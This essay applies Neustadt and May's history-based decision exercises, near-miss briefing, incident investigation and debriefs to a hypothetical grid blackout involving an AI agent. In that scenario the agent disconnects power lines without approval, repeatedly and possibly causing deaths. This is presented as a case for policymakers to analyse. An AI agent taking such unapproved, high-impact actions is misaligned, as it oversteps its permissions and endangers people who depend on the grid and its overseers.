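In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Neustadt and the historian Ernest May present about a dozen short exercises to slow officials down before they act. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the main one. Officials list what they know, what is unclear and what they are only presuming. They then list the similarities and differences for every historical analogy anyone offers.

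Advisers first have to work out how much time they have. Renshon and Renshon cite an experiment in which two groups had the same amount of time to finish a task, but one was told it would have to hurry. That group thought of fewer alternatives and gave less thought to the consequences. On the morning after the power cut, the energy secretary has to decide whether agents may keep switching lines that day, but not whether to ban them nationally.

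Her first list might look like this.

| Status | Entries on the first morning |
|---|---|
| Known | Two lines disconnected before the others overloaded. The agent had permission to disconnect lines. Somebody used a contractor's password that night. |
| Unclear | Who or what disconnected the two lines. Whether an engineer could have stopped it. Whether other power companies use the same agent. |
| Presumed | The agent malfunctioned. The password had something to do with the blackout. Switching off similar agents would make the grid safer. |

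The presumptions need the most attention. The agent may have followed its instructions exactly by protecting a transformer. If so, the company needs different instructions, because a more reliable agent would cause the same blackout again. Switching off similar agents could also be dangerous during a heatwave if engineers are out of practice. Somebody should ask Alexander's question about each presumption. The record of who sent the command to disconnect the lines would settle most of the argument about the agent.

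The second list covers the analogies that people are likely to offer.

| Analogy | Likenesses | Differences | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Lines failed one after another; the weather was hot; software played a part | The software hid the problem but switched nothing; there was no suspicious login; the grid had no binding reliability standards | Stricter rules for power companies |
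| Attack on Ukraine's grid, 2015 | A whole region lost power; there was a suspicious login; remote commands may have cut the power | People gave the commands; no AI agent had control; power returned within hours | Better defences against hackers |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A complex system failed quickly; dozens of people died early on; critics had warned of an accident | There is no fallout; no other country suffered; the harm ended when the power came back | Broad limits on the technology |

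May's rule was that officials should keep talking until they have listed at least three likenesses and three differences. All three analogies meet this standard, even Chernobyl, whose differences matter far more than its likenesses, so counting isn't enough. The lists are more useful for finding the fact a choice depends on. Whether 2003 or Ukraine is the better guide depends mostly on who disconnected the two lines, which is still in the "unclear" row.

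The historian Joseph Stieb doubts that leaders should look for lessons in history at all. In *History Has No Lessons for You* (2024), he argues that a specific lesson seldom fits another case, while a general one is usually too obvious to help. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the Munich analogy favored fighting and the Vietnam analogy favored staying out. Donato replies that leaders will draw analogies anyway, so they may as well check them. Neustadt and May thought that considering several analogies usually works better than fixating on one, according to The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*. Stieb is right that the lists can't settle whether to follow Munich or Vietnam, but advisers can use them to make sure a cabinet hears both analogies.

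Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy's advisers compared an air strike on Cuba with Pearl Harbor and argued about how far the comparison held. Even in this case, Kennedy and his advisers had gaps in their knowledge. Kennedy remarked that the Soviet move was as dangerous as if America had put missiles in Turkey, and his adviser McGeorge Bundy answered, "Well we did, Mr. President." In 1979 the Carter administration was alarmed to find a Soviet brigade in Cuba, and only later learned that it had almost certainly been there since 1962. A simple timeline of the issue, another of Neustadt and May's exercises, might have prevented the alarm.

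These cases illustrate the methods but don't test them. Neustadt and May knew how each story had ended when they chose it, which risks outcome bias, and Kennedy may also have been lucky. Daily Kos' *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015) mentions surveys in which the two men's former students said the most useful exercise was studying the history of the organisations they dealt with. The surveys don't show whether this improved their decisions.

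It is also hard to know when an analogy has influenced a decision. *Statecraft, Decision-Making, and the Varieties of Historical Experience* (Inboden 2013) notes that George H. W. Bush wrote to his children about appeasement just before the 1991 Gulf War. Even this letter doesn't show whether the Munich analogy persuaded him to fight or only helped him explain a decision he had already made. If a leader is using an analogy only to justify a choice, the lists are unlikely to change her mind, though they may help others in the room challenge her.

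### Briefing a near miss

Suppose the agent had disconnected the same two lines on a mild evening, and nobody had lost power. The secretary would probably feel reassured, as people in the near-miss experiments often did. Her adviser would have to explain that luck prevented a blackout without pretending that one almost happened.

An honest briefing could be very short: "Last night the agent disconnected two lines without approval. Demand was low, so nobody lost power. If demand had been high enough for a blackout, as it is on about 30 days a year, no safeguard would have prevented one. The agent has done this four times in the past twelve months."

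If the agent had acted on a random evening, the chance of a blackout would have been about one in 12. Advisers would therefore be exaggerating if they said "we came within minutes of disaster", but it would also be false to say "the system coped". If the agent acts four times a year on random days, it should cause a blackout about once every three years. The true risk is probably higher, because transformers tend to overheat on hot days, when demand is also high.

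Nobody has tested a briefing like this on ministers. In the hurricane experiments, near misses still had a strong effect on people who already knew the probability of damage, so figures may not be enough. Describing what a blackout on a hot day would have been like should help, provided that the adviser gives the odds at the same time.

Organisations can also become better at noticing near misses. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and colleagues, reports from NASA records and experiments that people were more likely to recognise a near miss when they saw the project as important or when the organisation emphasised safety. A minister who asks about near misses at every meeting may therefore hear about more of them, though the study did not show that recognising them prevents accidents.

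### Investigating the cause

The usual model for investigating a serious AI incident is an air-accident board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't regulate or punish anybody, and American law bars people from using its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Company engineers are allowed to help because they know the equipment, but lawyers and insurers are not allowed to take part. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules also require no-blame investigations of near misses.

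In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian, the first such death. The NTSB concluded that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers badly and Arizona for weak oversight.

After the crash, the board took about two months to publish its first facts and 20 months to publish its full findings. A policy window has usually closed by then. A leader can act on the early facts with temporary measures and wait for the full report before making permanent ones. If she waits, she may lose the chance to pass a permanent law, so she has to weigh that against the risk of passing one early that doesn't address the cause.

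Flying has become much safer since governments set up these boards, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved too, so nobody can say how much of the gain is due to investigations. A similar board for AI would also need strong legal powers. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025. It explains that contracts typically prevent AI developers and the companies that use their systems from seeing each other's data, so each can blame the other. Investigators often can't even find out which system was involved. After the power cut, a board would need legal authority to demand records from the developer, the power company and the contractor.

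### Reviewing the lesson and looking for cases that ended well

Renshon and Renshon advise leaders to set a date for re-examining their basic assumptions, but doubt that many will. The swine flu reviews showed that a date isn't enough. Reviewers also need the original assumptions and triggers, and at least some reviewers should have had no part in the original decision.

An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a law, but they can renew it with little scrutiny. After September 11, Congress put expiry dates on 16 provisions of the Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance. At the first renewal, it made 14 of them permanent.

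Debriefs, which are structured discussions of what went well and badly, have stronger evidence behind them. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), a meta-analysis by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, covers 46 samples and finds that debriefs improve performance by 0.67 standard deviations. That would lift an average team above about three-quarters of the teams that held no debrief. A 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found an average effect of 0.79. But the research is mostly about people such as soldiers and medical teams, who soon repeat a similar task and can see whether they have improved. A cabinet may wait years for its next serious AI incident, and half its members may have been replaced by then.

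Reviewers should also look for similar cases that ended well. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, engineers argued about whether cold weather damaged the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Managers looked only at the earlier flights with damaged seals and saw no clear pattern, because damage had occurred in both cold and warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

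For the power cut, investigators should count how often agents and engineers each disconnected two lines, including the many times when nothing happened. Suppose agents did it 400 times and caused one blackout, while engineers did it 900 times and caused three. The agents' record would be slightly better, at one in 400 against one in 300, although one blackout is far too few to be sure. But if all the harmless cases happened in cool weather, the agents' record would be little evidence of their safety in a heatwave.

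### When the adviser has an agenda

Advisers have careers, friends and causes of their own, and all of these methods give them chances to steer a leader. Sencer tied mass vaccination to the deadline for buying eggs, which left everyone else two weeks to question it. Whoever writes the exercise, proposes the trigger or chooses the analogies can influence the outcome without saying anything false.

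The hardest ethical question is whether to use vivid stories. Suppose an adviser thinks a minister is ignoring the danger of AI agents, and tells her about the old man who died of cold after an agent cut off his electricity. The story may bring her closer to the truth if she was underestimating the danger, but it will take her further away if she was already overestimating it. She may also remember the man but forget that the real fault was the lack of a human check.

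One test of whether an adviser is using a story fairly is whether they would tell an equally moving one that supported the opposite policy, such as one about a patient who died because a hospital had withdrawn a good diagnostic system. It would be even better if a colleague who disagrees chose the opposing story and the adviser gave the base rate with both. This takes longer, and the minister may find it less persuasive, which would probably bother only an adviser who was trying to win the argument.

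Steve Kramer, who commissioned the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, said he had meant it as a warning about AI. People who are sure that leaders are underlearning can feel entitled to exaggerate an incident or stage one. If officials discover the deception, they will have good reason to distrust the next warning, even if it is true.

Advisers should also tell the leader which policy they favoured before the incident, because that preference may shape their advice, just as a senator's record helps a forecaster predict the senator's response. Advisers don't have to be neutral, and those who have spent years on a subject rarely are. But the leader answers to voters for the decision, so she should have enough information to reach a different conclusion from her advisers.
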